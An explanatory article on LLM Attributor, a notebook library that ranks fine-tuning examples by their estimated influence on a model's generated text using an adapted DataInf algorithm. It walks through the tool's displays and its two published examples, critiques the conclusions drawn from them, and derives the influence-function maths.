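# LLM Attributor: a notebook tool that traces language-model text to its fine-tuning data

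## What is LLM Attributor, and what question does it answer?

LLM Attributor is an open-source Python library for people who fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset of their own. For a passage written by the fine-tuned model, the library estimates which examples in that dataset made the passage more or less likely. It displays these examples in a computational notebook, such as Jupyter, where programmers run code and see the results on the same page. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google Research released it in 2024.

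The typical user is a developer whose model has written something false. *LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a developer who has fine-tuned a model on recent articles about disasters. Users report that the model blames the 2023 Hawaii wildfires on directed-energy weapons, a conspiracy theory. The developer wants to know which training examples caused this. If a single bad social-media post did, deleting it and retraining may fix the problem, but cleaning the data won't help if nothing in it accounts for the answer.

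A user can ask the model for its evidence, but Lee and colleagues point out that models often respond with references that do not exist. Developers can also train a model on examples that include written-out reasoning, but someone has to supply that reasoning for every example. LLM Attributor instead traces the model's text to its training data.

### What it means for an example to cause an output

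A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts using a measure of error called the loss. The loss on a given text is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually follow. It is the negative logarithm of that probability, usually averaged over the tokens.

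For each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry measures how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on the smaller dataset. Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. For example, a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 would add the product of a 5,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-5,000 matrix, which together hold 80,000 numbers. The gradient shrinks in the same proportion, which matters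 for tracing outputs to data because the usual methods need a gradient for every training example. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report that LoRA makes each example's gradient orders of magnitude smaller in *Bergson*, which describes a newer attribution library from the research group EleutherAI.

Training blends the effects of all the examples into the same parameters, and nothing in the finished model records which example contributed what. So the developer's question needs a definition before anyone can answer it. The standard definition is an experiment: remove one example, train again without it, and compare the two models. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, write the result as a difference of losses. Applied to a passage that a model has generated, it reads:

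*score of an example = loss on the passage after training without the example − loss on the passage after training with it*

In an invented example, the model trained on everything gives the phrase "directed-energy weapons" a probability of 0.4, and the model retrained without a certain post gives it 0.1. The loss on the phrase rises from about 0.92 to 2.30, so the post's score is the difference, about 1.4. A positive score means that training on the post made the phrase more likely, and a negative score would mean that it made the phrase less likely. Training-data attribution estimates this score, or something close to it, for every example in the dataset. The score does not measure whether the generated text is true, because the loss measures only how likely the model is to write a passage, and a falsehood that the model is likely to write has a low loss.

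The experiment requires a new training run for every example, and in practice one run each is not enough. Two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models because the starting values and the order of the examples vary at random, and this variation can easily hide the effect of a single example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows this with a small network trained on data about concrete. Models trained with a different example removed each time gave such similar and noisy outputs that predicted and measured effects hardly correlated. A clear correlation appeared only after averaging over many retrained models.

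*LoRIF* (2026) shows how much retraining this takes for a language model. It measured the effect of removing just 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 text sequences, using the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 with one example missing, or 2,550 models in all. Doing the same for all 1,024 examples would take more than 51,000 runs.

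Even with unlimited computing power, removing one example at a time may be the wrong test. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that it tends to miss effects that belong to a group of examples. If ten near-identical posts spread the conspiracy theory, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each scores close to zero even though the ten together are the cause. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, addresses this by considering every possible subset of the data, but the number of training runs doubles with each additional example. Quirke and colleagues regard that as infeasible for even tiny datasets. The methods in their library instead assume that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of the effects of removing its members, an assumption that fails for the ten posts.

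Influence functions are the usual substitute for all this retraining. Frank Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. They approximate what would happen if training gave an example very slightly more or less weight, which is a much smaller change than deleting it. The calculation needs only the finished model. It estimates how far the parameters would shift, and then how that shift would change the loss on the passage. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reasonably gives the cost of retraining as the reason for using them, but the developer still gets an estimate of what retraining would show, not the actual result. For large models, the calculation needs further shortcuts. LLM Attributor uses an adapted form of one, an algorithm called DataInf.

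### Three things called attribution

Researchers also use the word "attribution" for work that has little to do with training data, and several tools that look alike on screen are built to answer different questions.

Many of them highlight parts of the prompt. They show which of the user's words the output depended on, for instance by hiding or replacing a word and observing how the output changes. Lee and colleagues name three tools of this kind, Inseq, LIT and Transformers-Interpret, and object that the prompt alone cannot explain behaviour that comes from training. For the wildfire answer the objection is fair. A highlighter might show that the answer hung on the words "Hawaii" and "wildfires", but the weapons were never in the prompt. For other failures the prompt is the right place to look. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey that shares several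 authors with LLM Attributor, report that such methods have found the words responsible when someone planted harmful text in a prompt. (There is also a literature on attributing behaviour to neurons and layers inside the model, which *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets beside attribution to inputs and to data.)

Other systems look for documents that agree with the output, much like citations. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution and contrast it with contributive attribution, which identifies the training sources that led the model to its output. In their running example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. Any document with that figure corroborates the answer, whichever model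 gave it and whether or not the document was in the training data. A contributive source must come from that model's training data, and is judged by what the model would have done without it. A document can therefore agree with the output without having affected it. Worledge and colleagues also warn that methods for finding influential examples sometimes pick out texts unrelated to the subject.

Worledge and colleagues point out that removing a source can change the loss on an answer without changing what the answer claims. If the retrained model gave the moon's diameter as 3,475,000 metres, the loss on the original wording might be very different while the claim stayed the same. They would therefore like methods that compare the claims themselves, but existing work, including LLM Attributor, uses losses and probabilities. A high score from LLM Attributor means that an example made these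 words more likely, but the model might have made the same claim without it.

Searching the training data for text that resembles an output is different from finding the text that caused it, though the two are easy to confuse. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the Allen Institute for AI that finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and the 4.6 trillion tokens on which the model trained, in about four and a half seconds. They consider influence functions intractable at that scale, and they tell readers not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

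*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents an interface without such a warning. Its "Influence Tracing" feature converts the user's prompt into a vector and retrieves the training documents whose vectors are closest. This similarity search does not estimate what the model would have done without those documents, so despite its name, the feature does not measure influence in the sense that matters for the wildfire question.

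### The project

By 2024 there were several algorithms for contributive attribution in large models, but Lee and colleagues write that there had been "little research on how to present the attribution results to people". Nguyen and colleagues made a related criticism the same year, after interviewing ten people who work with machine learning and surveying 31 model developers. They found that the field was focused on faster approximations and had done few studies of users. They also found that training-data attribution was most useful to people who build models, who are LLM Attributor's intended users. However, the developers in the study generally preferred attribution to groups of examples, and LLM Attributor scores examples one by one.

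The library has eight authors. Seongmin Lee, Zijie J. Wang, Aishwarya Chakravarthy, Alec Helbling, ShengYun Peng, Mansi Phute and Duen Horng Chau were at Georgia Tech, and Minsuk Kahng was at Google Research. They posted the full paper as a preprint in April 2024. *LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a three-page version that they presented as a demonstration at AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, in Philadelphia in February 2025.

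Anyone can use and modify the code under its MIT licence, and can install it with one command from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the standard public repository of Python software. The setup code in the README takes directories for a LLaMA2 model, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and the fine-tuned model, along with the training dataset. LLaMA2 is a family of models that Meta released in 2023, and both published examples use its 13-billion-parameter chat version. Using a newer model would probably require adapting the code.

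The training dataset in that list is the fine-tuning data. The library does not score the much larger body of text on which Meta first trained LLaMA2. If a model learned a false claim from that earlier text, the library will still rank the fine-tuning examples and put one at the top.

Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Attributor* page, an automatic index entry last synchronised in April 2025, dates the repository to February 2024 and its latest code change to 21 June 2024. OpenTrain's *LLM Attributor* page, last checked on 17 June 2026, gives a later date for the latest change, 17 September 2025. It also lists no tagged releases, no automated checks and no list of the other packages the code needs, so newcomers have to work those out from the source. PyPI carries version 0.1.0, and Ecosyste.ms' *llm-attributor* entry for the package shows the same age for its first and latest releases. The one-line installation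 may therefore install older code than the repository holds.

Newer libraries are designed to compute scores for larger models and datasets. Quirke and colleagues built Bergson, which appeared in June 2026, to spread the work over several machines. In September, *dattri-LLM* (2026) introduced a library for attribution at the scale of large language models.

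## What does a developer see, and what do the two published examples show?

LLM Attributor has two displays. The Main View lists the training examples that most raised or lowered a passage's likelihood, and the Comparison View does this for two passages side by side. Lee and colleagues explain the displays through two stories with invented users: Louis, a college technologist, and Megan, a developer. They also supply a demonstration notebook for each story, so readers can try the displays.

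### The Main View

Louis wants to use text from a model in an introductory finance course he is planning. He fine-tunes LLaMA2 on wealth-alpaca-lora, an open dataset of finance questions and answers, and asks it what "IPO" means in the stock market. The model writes a paragraph about initial public offerings, in which a company sells its shares to the public for the first time. Most of it looks convincing, but Louis wants to check the definition before he teaches it.

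Scores for the whole paragraph would reflect the surrounding text as well as the definition, so Louis runs `select_tokens`, which displays the text and lets him highlight part of it with the mouse. He marks the spelled-out acronym and the definition, and the function returns the positions of those tokens. He then gives the prompt, the text and the positions to `attribute`, which opens the Main View. For a model's first attribution, the library also has to compute and save gradients for every training example, which users can do in advance with `preprocess`.

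The Main View lists the data points (single training examples, here a question with its answer) that most supported the selected words, which have the highest attribution scores, and those that most worked against them, which have the lowest. Louis sees two of each and can raise this to ten with a drop-down menu. Each entry shows the data point's number, score and first few words. Clicking an entry opens the full text and any details the dataset includes, such as a web address.

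Beside the list are ten keywords from the high-scoring data points on display and ten from the low-scoring ones. The library picks them with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula that favours words that are common in one document and rare in the rest of the collection. In its usual form, it is:

*weight of a word in a document = times the word occurs in the document × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)*

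In an invented dataset of 1,000 data points, the word "the" occurs in all of them, so its weight is zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If "ipo" occurs four times in one data point and appears in only ten data points overall, its weight in that data point is 4 × ln(100), or about 18. When Louis points at a keyword, the display highlights the data points that contain it. The keywords depend only on word counts, so a prominent keyword may not be the part of the text that affected the model. Lee and colleagues leave scoring individual words within a data point to future work.

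A histogram shows how many data points in the whole dataset fall into each range of scores. From it, a developer can see whether the top data point scores far above the rest or only slightly above hundreds of others. Pointing at a bar highlights the data points in it.

In Louis's case, data points #273 and #545 have the highest scores. He notices "ipo" among the keywords, points at it and finds that #273 contains the word. The data point is a question about why a stock's opening price would differ from its offering price, with a response. According to Lee and colleagues, the response clarifies the definition of an IPO in a passage that begins "IPO from Wikipedia states", and this agrees with the model's definition. Louis decides that the model's text is credible and puts it in his course. (They don't describe the contents of #545.)

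Louis's conclusion doesn't follow. A training example that agrees with the output may be where the model got its words, but the example can be wrong. In Megan's story, the highest-scoring data point also agrees with the model's output, which is a conspiracy theory. If anything should reassure Louis, it is the reliability of the source, and he could have looked up "IPO" in Wikipedia without attribution.

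Also, #273 may not contain the definition. The question and the quoted phrase match a discussion on the personal finance site of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The Wikipedia passage quoted there explains how companies price an IPO and what happens when the price is too low or too high. It never defines the term or spells out the acronym. If #273 is a copy of that answer, it covers the right subject but lacks the words that Louis selected.

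LLaMA2 had probably learned what an IPO is before Louis fine-tuned it, from text that the library doesn't score. He could check by asking the original model the same question. If it gave the same definition, the fine-tuning data might not be the source.

### The Comparison View

Megan's model blames the 2023 Hawaii wildfires on directed-energy weapons, a conspiracy theory that circulated online. The BBC's August 2023 article *Hawaii wildfires* reports that posts blaming a "directed energy weapon", a laser beam or an explosion had attracted millions of views. Someone had added a laser beam to one popular image of a burning church.

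Megan first uses `generate` to produce more answers to the same prompt, and finds that the model occasionally gives "dry weather" as the cause. To find out what in the data favours the weapons explanation over the weather one, she opens the "dry weather" answer in an editing function, replaces the phrase with "directed-energy weapons", and passes the result to `compare`. (Lee and colleagues call the editing function `text_edit` in their main text and `edit_text` in a figure caption, so users may have to try both names.) Editing saves her from writing a whole alternative answer, which would matter more with a long text.

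The Comparison View puts the generated text on the left in blue and the user's version on the right in orange. Each side has its own data points and keywords, and a two-sided histogram shows both sets of scores. Megan opens the highest-scoring data point on the right, #1388, and finds a post on X claiming that Joe Biden had confirmed the use of directed-energy weapons. Most of the data points on the left have little to do with the Hawaii fires; one is about evacuations in the path of Tropical Storm Hilary. The scores for "dry weather" cluster around zero, while those for "directed-energy weapons" tend to be positive.

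Megan concludes that #1388 is the main reason for the false answer and that the dataset has too little accurate information about the cause of the fires. The irrelevant articles on the left do suggest a gap in the data. Meta released LLaMA2 in July 2023, a month before the fires, so the original model could not have learned about them. But its training text presumably included plenty about dry weather and wildfires, which would explain why the model sometimes gave the dry-weather answer without support from any particular article.

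The histogram is harder to explain if #1388 alone was responsible, because we would then expect one high score and the rest near zero. Instead, the scores generally lean positive, which means that many other data points also appeared to support the phrase. The dataset may have contained several posts about the theory, since it spread so widely, and deleting one of them might then change very little. Or the scores may reflect something that disaster articles have in common, such as their style. Megan could investigate by opening the data points behind the right-hand bars, but in the story she doesn't.

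The developer would need to read the high-scoring data points before deleting any. The BBC article repeats the phrase "directed energy weapon" to refute the claim, but training on it could still make the model more likely to produce those words when asked about the fires. An attribution score doesn't distinguish a rumour from its correction, so deleting every high-scoring data point unread might remove both.

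A text search for "directed energy weapons" would probably have found #1388 too. The example therefore demonstrates the display well, but it doesn't show that attribution can find a cause that a text search would miss.

### Does the repair confirm the diagnosis?

Megan deletes #1388, adds reliable articles about the causes of the fires, and fine-tunes the model again. Lee and colleagues report that the model then consistently gives accurate answers, such as dry and gusty weather, and no longer produces conspiracy theories. This is the closest either example comes to the remove-and-retrain experiment that defines an attribution score.

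But Megan removed #1388 and added the new articles at the same time. The new articles answer the question the model had been getting wrong, so they might have corrected it even with #1388 still in the dataset. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the diagnosis was right.

To separate the two effects, Megan would need four versions of the dataset: the original, one with the post deleted, one with the articles added, and one with both changes. She would also need several training runs on each version, since two runs on identical data can produce different models. She could then ask each model about the fires many times and count the answers that named the weapons as the cause. A large drop after the deletion alone would be evidence for the ranking, especially if deleting some other article about Hawaii had no such effect. Lee and colleagues give no such counts, writing only that the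 original model "often" gave the false answer and that the repaired one "consistently" gave accurate ones.

Making both changes is sensible because Megan wants a model that works, but the ranking directly supports only the deletion. It includes only data points already in the dataset, so she had to infer that an article was missing because the results were so irrelevant.

The repaired answer is also incomplete, because "dry and gusty weather" describes the conditions but not what started the fire. *Fire Scene Examination* (2024), from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), covers the Lahaina fire, the most severe of the Maui wildfires. Investigators concluded that a broken power line hit the ground while still live and set fire to vegetation. Firefighters thought they had put the fire out, but it rekindled that afternoon. Strong winds and dry vegetation made the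 conditions dangerous. ATF issued its findings in September 2024, five months after the LLM Attributor preprint, so Lee and colleagues could not have used them in the example. Still, a developer who wants to know whether an answer is accurate has to check it against outside evidence, as Louis should have done.

The three-page version from 2025 keeps the wildfire comparison as a captioned figure but leaves out Louis's story and the repair. Neither version measures how often the top-ranked data points are the right ones or reports a study with real users.

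### What developers want to see

The best available evidence on users comes from interviews and a survey by Nguyen and colleagues. Between June and September 2023, they interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning outside academic research, in areas such as health care, human resources and self-driving vehicles. None had heard of training-data attribution. Those who only used finished systems generally had little interest in the training data, but developers spent much of their time on it and often blamed errors on data faults such as wrong labels, missing entries or outdated records.

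For the survey, in mid-2024, Nguyen and colleagues built a mock debugging tool. The 31 participants had to investigate a misidentified bird in a photograph and an error by a credit-scoring model. For each error, they chose what the tool should tell them about the training data:

- the effect of removing training examples, changing their labels, or giving them ten times the weight
- whether to measure that effect by the loss, the probability of the correct answer, or the probability of the answer the model gave
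- how many training examples to inspect, from one to ten

Participants disagreed about the action, with 39% of the choices going to extra weight, 38% to removal and 23% to changed labels. The loss was the most popular measure, with 48%, but the preference was not statistically significant. The only clear result was for the number of examples, where 64% of the choices were for ten, the maximum offered, and nobody chose one or two. No participant therefore chose the effect of removing one example on the loss, which is the score that most research tries to estimate.

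Their written comments help explain this. A group of examples gave them a better overview of an error and let them check their ideas about its cause, although some wanted the group small enough to manage. Their preferred action depended on the cause they suspected. For instance, those who thought the dataset lacked variety often proposed adding data, much as Megan did.

By this standard, LLM Attributor's default of two data points at each end is too few. The menu goes up to ten, but the tool scores each one separately rather than estimating the effect of changing all ten together. The Comparison View seems closer to what the participants described, since it lets developers start from their own idea of what the model should have written.

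These results may not fully carry over to generated text, because ten news articles take much longer to read than ten bird photographs take to look at. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that their sample was small, that they recruited partly through personal contacts, and that using a mock tool differs from working in a real workplace.

Showing more data points helps only if they are worth reading. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, argue that the top-ranked examples often include near-duplicates, as well as outliers that score highly for almost any output. They fine-tuned three models of up to about a billion parameters and tested how well they could reproduce an output's gradient by combining the gradients of a few selected examples. The ten examples ranked most influential by DataInf, the algorithm that LLM Attributor adapts, reproduced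 the gradient less well than ten random examples.

The test may exaggerate the problem. It requires the weights on the selected examples to add up to one, so examples with very large gradients can overshoot the target even when they point in the right direction. The *least* influential examples did better than random ones, but that doesn't seem a good reason to show them to anyone. More practically, choosing a varied set from the top 100 worked better than taking the first few, which is what LLM Attributor does. Schoenegger and Roth did not test any of these selections on people.

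A user study of an interface can be small. Eighteen computer science students tried *ELIA*, an interface whose "Influence Tracing" feature is really a similarity search, in sessions of about an hour each. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* reports that the students found the heatmap of influential prompt words the hardest part to use, giving it a median rating of 3 out of 5. Even the novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, though the questions may simply have been easy. A harder test for LLM Attributor would be to plant a bad example in a dataset and time developers as they looked for it, some with the Main View and some with a text search.

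## How does the tool compute an attribution score?

LLM Attributor builds its lists and histograms from one number per data point, the attribution score. It computes this score with an adapted version of DataInf, an algorithm that approximates an influence function, which itself approximates the effect of retraining. Each approximation reduces the computation needed but can change how the data points rank.

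### The influence function

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) calculate how giving a data point slightly more weight changes the parameters and, in turn, the loss on the passage.

The data point's gradient, g, determines which way it pushes the parameters. How far they move also depends on the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction around its minimum. The parameters can shift a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but they hardly move where it curves sharply, because even a small move there raises the loss on the rest of the data. For each unit of weight added to the data point, the parameters shift by −H⁻¹g, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

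The effect on the passage is the dot product of this shift with v, the gradient of the loss on the passage. (A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.) This gives:

*influence of the data point on the passage = −vᵀH⁻¹g*

A negative influence means that giving the data point more weight would lower the loss on the passage, so the data point supports the passage. LLM Attributor reverses this sign so that a positive attribution score means support. In the wildfire example, post #1388 has a negative influence on the loss for "directed-energy weapons" and therefore a positive score. Deleting one of n data points amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so reversing the sign of the influence and dividing by n estimates the change in loss that the remove-and-retrain experiment would show.

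The influence is also proportional to v, so a phrase with a larger gradient tends to get larger positive and negative scores across the whole dataset. The scores on the two sides of the Comparison View are therefore not quite on the same scale.

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential training images, its predictions closely matched the actual effect of deleting each image and retraining. They also left out H⁻¹ for another classifier, which distinguished 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared to help the classifier recognise a particular 7, although many actually made it less likely to recognise that image correctly.

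### Replacing the Hessian

The formula assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is generally true of a fine-tuned language model. H is also too large to work with, since it would have about 169 quintillion entries for a model with 13 billion parameters. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore adopts three substitutions from earlier work before adding its own.

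The first step is to replace the second derivatives with gradients. Multiplying every entry of a gradient g by every entry of g gives a square matrix, the outer product ggᵀ. For g = (2, 0), this matrix has a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The average of these matrices over the training data, G, replaces H.

Bartlett's second identity, a statistical result, justifies this when the outputs come from the model's own predictions, but Kwon and colleagues use the outputs in the training data. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that this can misrepresent the curvature. In an invented example, a model estimates an average and assumes that the data have a standard deviation of 1. The curvature of its loss is 1 whatever the data are, but if the real standard deviation is 2, the average squared gradient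 at the minimum is 4. The curvature and the average squared gradient agree when the model describes the data correctly, but Kunstner and colleagues argue that the conditions for a good match are unlikely to hold in practice.

The next substitution treats each layer of the model separately, ignoring how changes in one layer interact with changes in another, which replaces one huge matrix with many smaller ones. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) studied such shortcuts in small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. Better approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, but most of the error came from a later step in a different method, not from separating the layers.

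Finally, G usually has no inverse. With 1,000 data points and 80,000 parameters in a layer, G shows no curvature in at least 79,000 independent directions. Damping fixes this by adding a small positive number, λ, to each diagonal entry. Kwon and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry in the layer.

Damping also affects what the score means. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied a related method to models of up to 52 billion parameters. It interprets damped influence as the effect of giving a data point extra weight while a penalty keeps the model close to its current parameters and outputs. This is a more local change than deleting the data point and retraining.

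The influence is now the sum over layers of −vᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix. Kwon and colleagues call this the exact influence, but it is exact only in comparison with DataInf.

### DataInf's shortcut

The matrix G + λI is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI over all data points i. The exact method inverts this average, while DataInf inverts each term and then averages the inverses.

These are different calculations. With the numbers 1 and 4, the average is 2.5 and its inverse is 0.4, but the inverses are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. The advantage is that each term is easy to invert. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result in linear algebra, gives the answer directly:

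*(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) × [I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + gᵢ·gᵢ)]*

Averaging these inverses and putting them into the influence formula gives DataInf's influence for data point k in one layer:

*(1/λ) × [average over i of (v·gᵢ)(gᵢ·gₖ) / (λ + gᵢ·gᵢ) − v·gₖ]*

The last term, the gradient dot product, is the simplest score and ignores the Hessian. The average adjusts it for the overlap between gₖ and the gradients of all the data points, including k itself. The tool adds the results for every layer to get the total.

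The formula no longer contains a large matrix. The algorithm also avoids comparing every pair of data points. It first combines v with the averaged inverses into a single vector, then takes the dot product of that vector with each gradient. For n data points and L layers of D parameters each, Kwon and colleagues estimate that this takes about nDL operations, compared with nD²L + D³L for the exact method. With 1,000 data points and 80,000 parameters in a layer, that is 80 million operations per layer instead of more than 500 trillion, ignoring constant factors.

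### How much the shortcut changes the scores

This invented example has one layer, two parameters and two data points, so readers can check it by hand. Let the gradients be g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), with v = (1, 1) and λ = 1.

The exact influence uses the average of the outer products, a matrix with 2 and 0.5 on the diagonal. Damping raises these values to 3 and 1.5, whose inverses are 1/3 and 2/3. The influence is therefore −(2 × 1/3) for data point 1 and −(1 × 2/3) for data point 2, or −0.67 for both.

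DataInf damps and inverts each outer product, then averages the inverses. The first outer product has 5 and 1 on its diagonal after damping, so its inverse has 0.2 and 1. The second has 1 and 2, so its inverse has 1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.6 and 0.75, which give influences of −1.2 and −0.75.

| Method | Data point 1 | Data point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact influence | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| DataInf | −1.20 | −0.75 |
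| Gradient dot product | −2.00 | −1.00 |

Under the exact method, the two data points are equally influential. Data point 1 has the larger gradient, but the training loss curves more sharply in that direction. DataInf only partly corrects for this curvature, so it still scores data point 1 well above the other, though by a smaller margin than the dot product does.

Two extreme cases show when the shortcut is safe. Like the example, they are derived from DataInf's formula, not taken from Kwon and colleagues. If every data point has the same gradient g, the formula simplifies to −v·g / (λ + g·g), which equals the exact influence because averaging identical terms makes no difference.

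At the other extreme, every gradient is orthogonal to every other, meaning that their dot products are zero. Only the term for data point k itself then survives in the average, and the influence becomes:

*−(v·gₖ / λ) × [1 − (1/n) × gₖ·gₖ / (λ + gₖ·gₖ)]*

With 1,000 data points, the bracket is always between 0.999 and 1, so the DataInf score is almost exactly the dot product divided by λ. The exact influence is −v·gₖ / (λ + gₖ·gₖ/n), whose denominator reduces the scores of data points with large gradients.

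That reduction can be large. Under Kwon and colleagues' rule for λ, with 1,000 data points and 80,000 parameters, gₖ·gₖ/n is typically about 800 times λ. Suppose two data points have gradients at the same angle to v, but one gradient is ten times as long. DataInf gives the data point with the longer gradient about ten times the other's score, while the exact method gives it about a tenth. Real gradients fall between the two extremes, probably nearer the first when the training examples are very similar.

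Kwon and colleagues prove that if the gradient entries and λ stay within fixed bounds, the error in the inverse grows no faster than the square of the number of parameters in the layer. They therefore recommend DataInf for LoRA. In the earlier example, LoRA trained only 80,000 numbers for a weight matrix with 25 million entries, which lowers the limit on the error by a factor of almost 100,000. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a small error, though they acknowledge that their limit may be pessimistic. Their proof also has λ³ in the denominator, so the guarantee weakens quickly as damping decreases.

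### DataInf's original tests

In 2023, Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf's scores with exact influence scores on RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. They used this model because the exact calculation required too much computation for their larger ones. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on four classification datasets after flipping a fifth of the labels. On MRPC, a dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones at rank 1, the smallest LoRA setting, against 0.50 for the gradient dot product. The correlation generally fell at higher ranks, as expected from the error limit.

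With a correlation of 0.64, the rankings can still differ in many places. The correlation also measures agreement with the damped formula, whose results may differ from those of retraining.

The gain in speed was much clearer. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, DataInf computed 4,500 scores in 13 seconds at rank 4, while the exact method took 11,279 seconds, more than three hours. The dot product was faster still but worse at finding the flipped labels.

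Kwon and colleagues then tested the scores on Llama-2-13B-chat, the model in both of LLM Attributor's published examples. They fine-tuned it on ten types of arithmetic word problem and checked whether, for each test problem, the scores ranked training problems of the same type above the others. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen problem of the same type ranks above a randomly chosen one of another type, so a random ranking would give 0.5. On problems without written reasoning, DataInf scored 1.000 and the dot product scored 0.770.

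This is an easy test for a method meant to find causes. Each type of problem used one template with different numbers, such as a question about how many slices of pizza were left, so a text search would probably have done just as well. Kwon and colleagues also assumed that problems of the same type were the most influential, but didn't check this by retraining. The fine-tuned model answered only 20% of the problems correctly.

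Some of DataInf's advantage may come from how it combines layers. The plain dot product adds up the results from all layers, so those with the largest gradients dominate. DataInf divides each layer's result by that layer's λ, which is larger where the gradients are larger, so the layers contribute more equally. A dot product with the same adjustment would have been a useful comparison.

Kwon and colleagues did retrain in a further experiment. They kept the 70% of data points that DataInf rated most beneficial and trained RoBERTa-large again from scratch. On three of the four datasets, the new model was more accurate than one trained on all the data, including the flipped labels. That is good evidence that DataInf can help to clean a dataset, though it doesn't test whether the top few data points explain a particular output. (Later tests, including those by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024),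 in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, were much less favourable.)

### What LLM Attributor changes

According to Lee and colleagues, DataInf works well when the test prompts closely resemble the training data, but less well with free-form prompts. They attribute this to the order of the training data, which affects the parameters and therefore the gradients. A model given several articles about storms just before training ended might have different gradients from one given them earlier.

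Their remedy is to reshuffle the data every few iterations during fine-tuning, such as at the start of each epoch (a full pass through the dataset), and to save a checkpoint each time. The library scores every data point at every checkpoint and takes the median, so one unusual checkpoint has little effect. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5 have a median of 0.2 but a mean of 1.16. A developer who has kept only the final model would have to fine-tune again to get the checkpoints.

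Lee and colleagues give no figures for DataInf's weakness on free-form prompts or for the improvement, and their three-page version from 2025 repeats the explanation without adding any. They cite research showing that the order of examples can affect training, but this doesn't establish that order caused the problem here. Another possible cause is the variety of free-form text. If its gradients have little in common, DataInf moves towards the dot product, and reshuffling the data would not prevent that. They could test their explanation by planting data points with a known effect, fine-tuning on the data in several different orders, and checking whether the median ranks the planted points more reliably than the final checkpoint does.

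Using early checkpoints also has a theoretical drawback, because the influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, and early checkpoints are usually further from one than the final model is.

The other change saves time. Before the first attribution, LLM Attributor stores the gradient of every data point at every checkpoint, which can take a lot of disk space. For each new passage, it then computes only that passage's gradient at each checkpoint and combines it with the stored ones. The stored gradients remain valid until the model or the training data changes, so Megan would have to repeat the preprocessing after repairing her dataset and fine-tuning again.

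### TracIn, the alternative method

LLM Attributor also includes TracIn, partly as an example for users who want to add their own methods. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the ideal form of a data point's TracIn score as the total fall in the loss on the passage over all the training steps that used that data point. If each step uses one data point, the scores for the whole dataset add up to the total fall in the loss on the passage during training.

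Computing this directly would require knowing the passage before training began. Garima and colleagues therefore approximate the fall at each step by the step size times the dot product of the two gradients, and add up the results at a few saved checkpoints:

*TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of (step size × v·g)*

Both gradients come from the model at that checkpoint. A positive score already means support, so the sign doesn't need to be reversed. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune language models with variants such as Adam, which rescale the gradient. Garima and colleagues expect the formula to remain useful with these variants.

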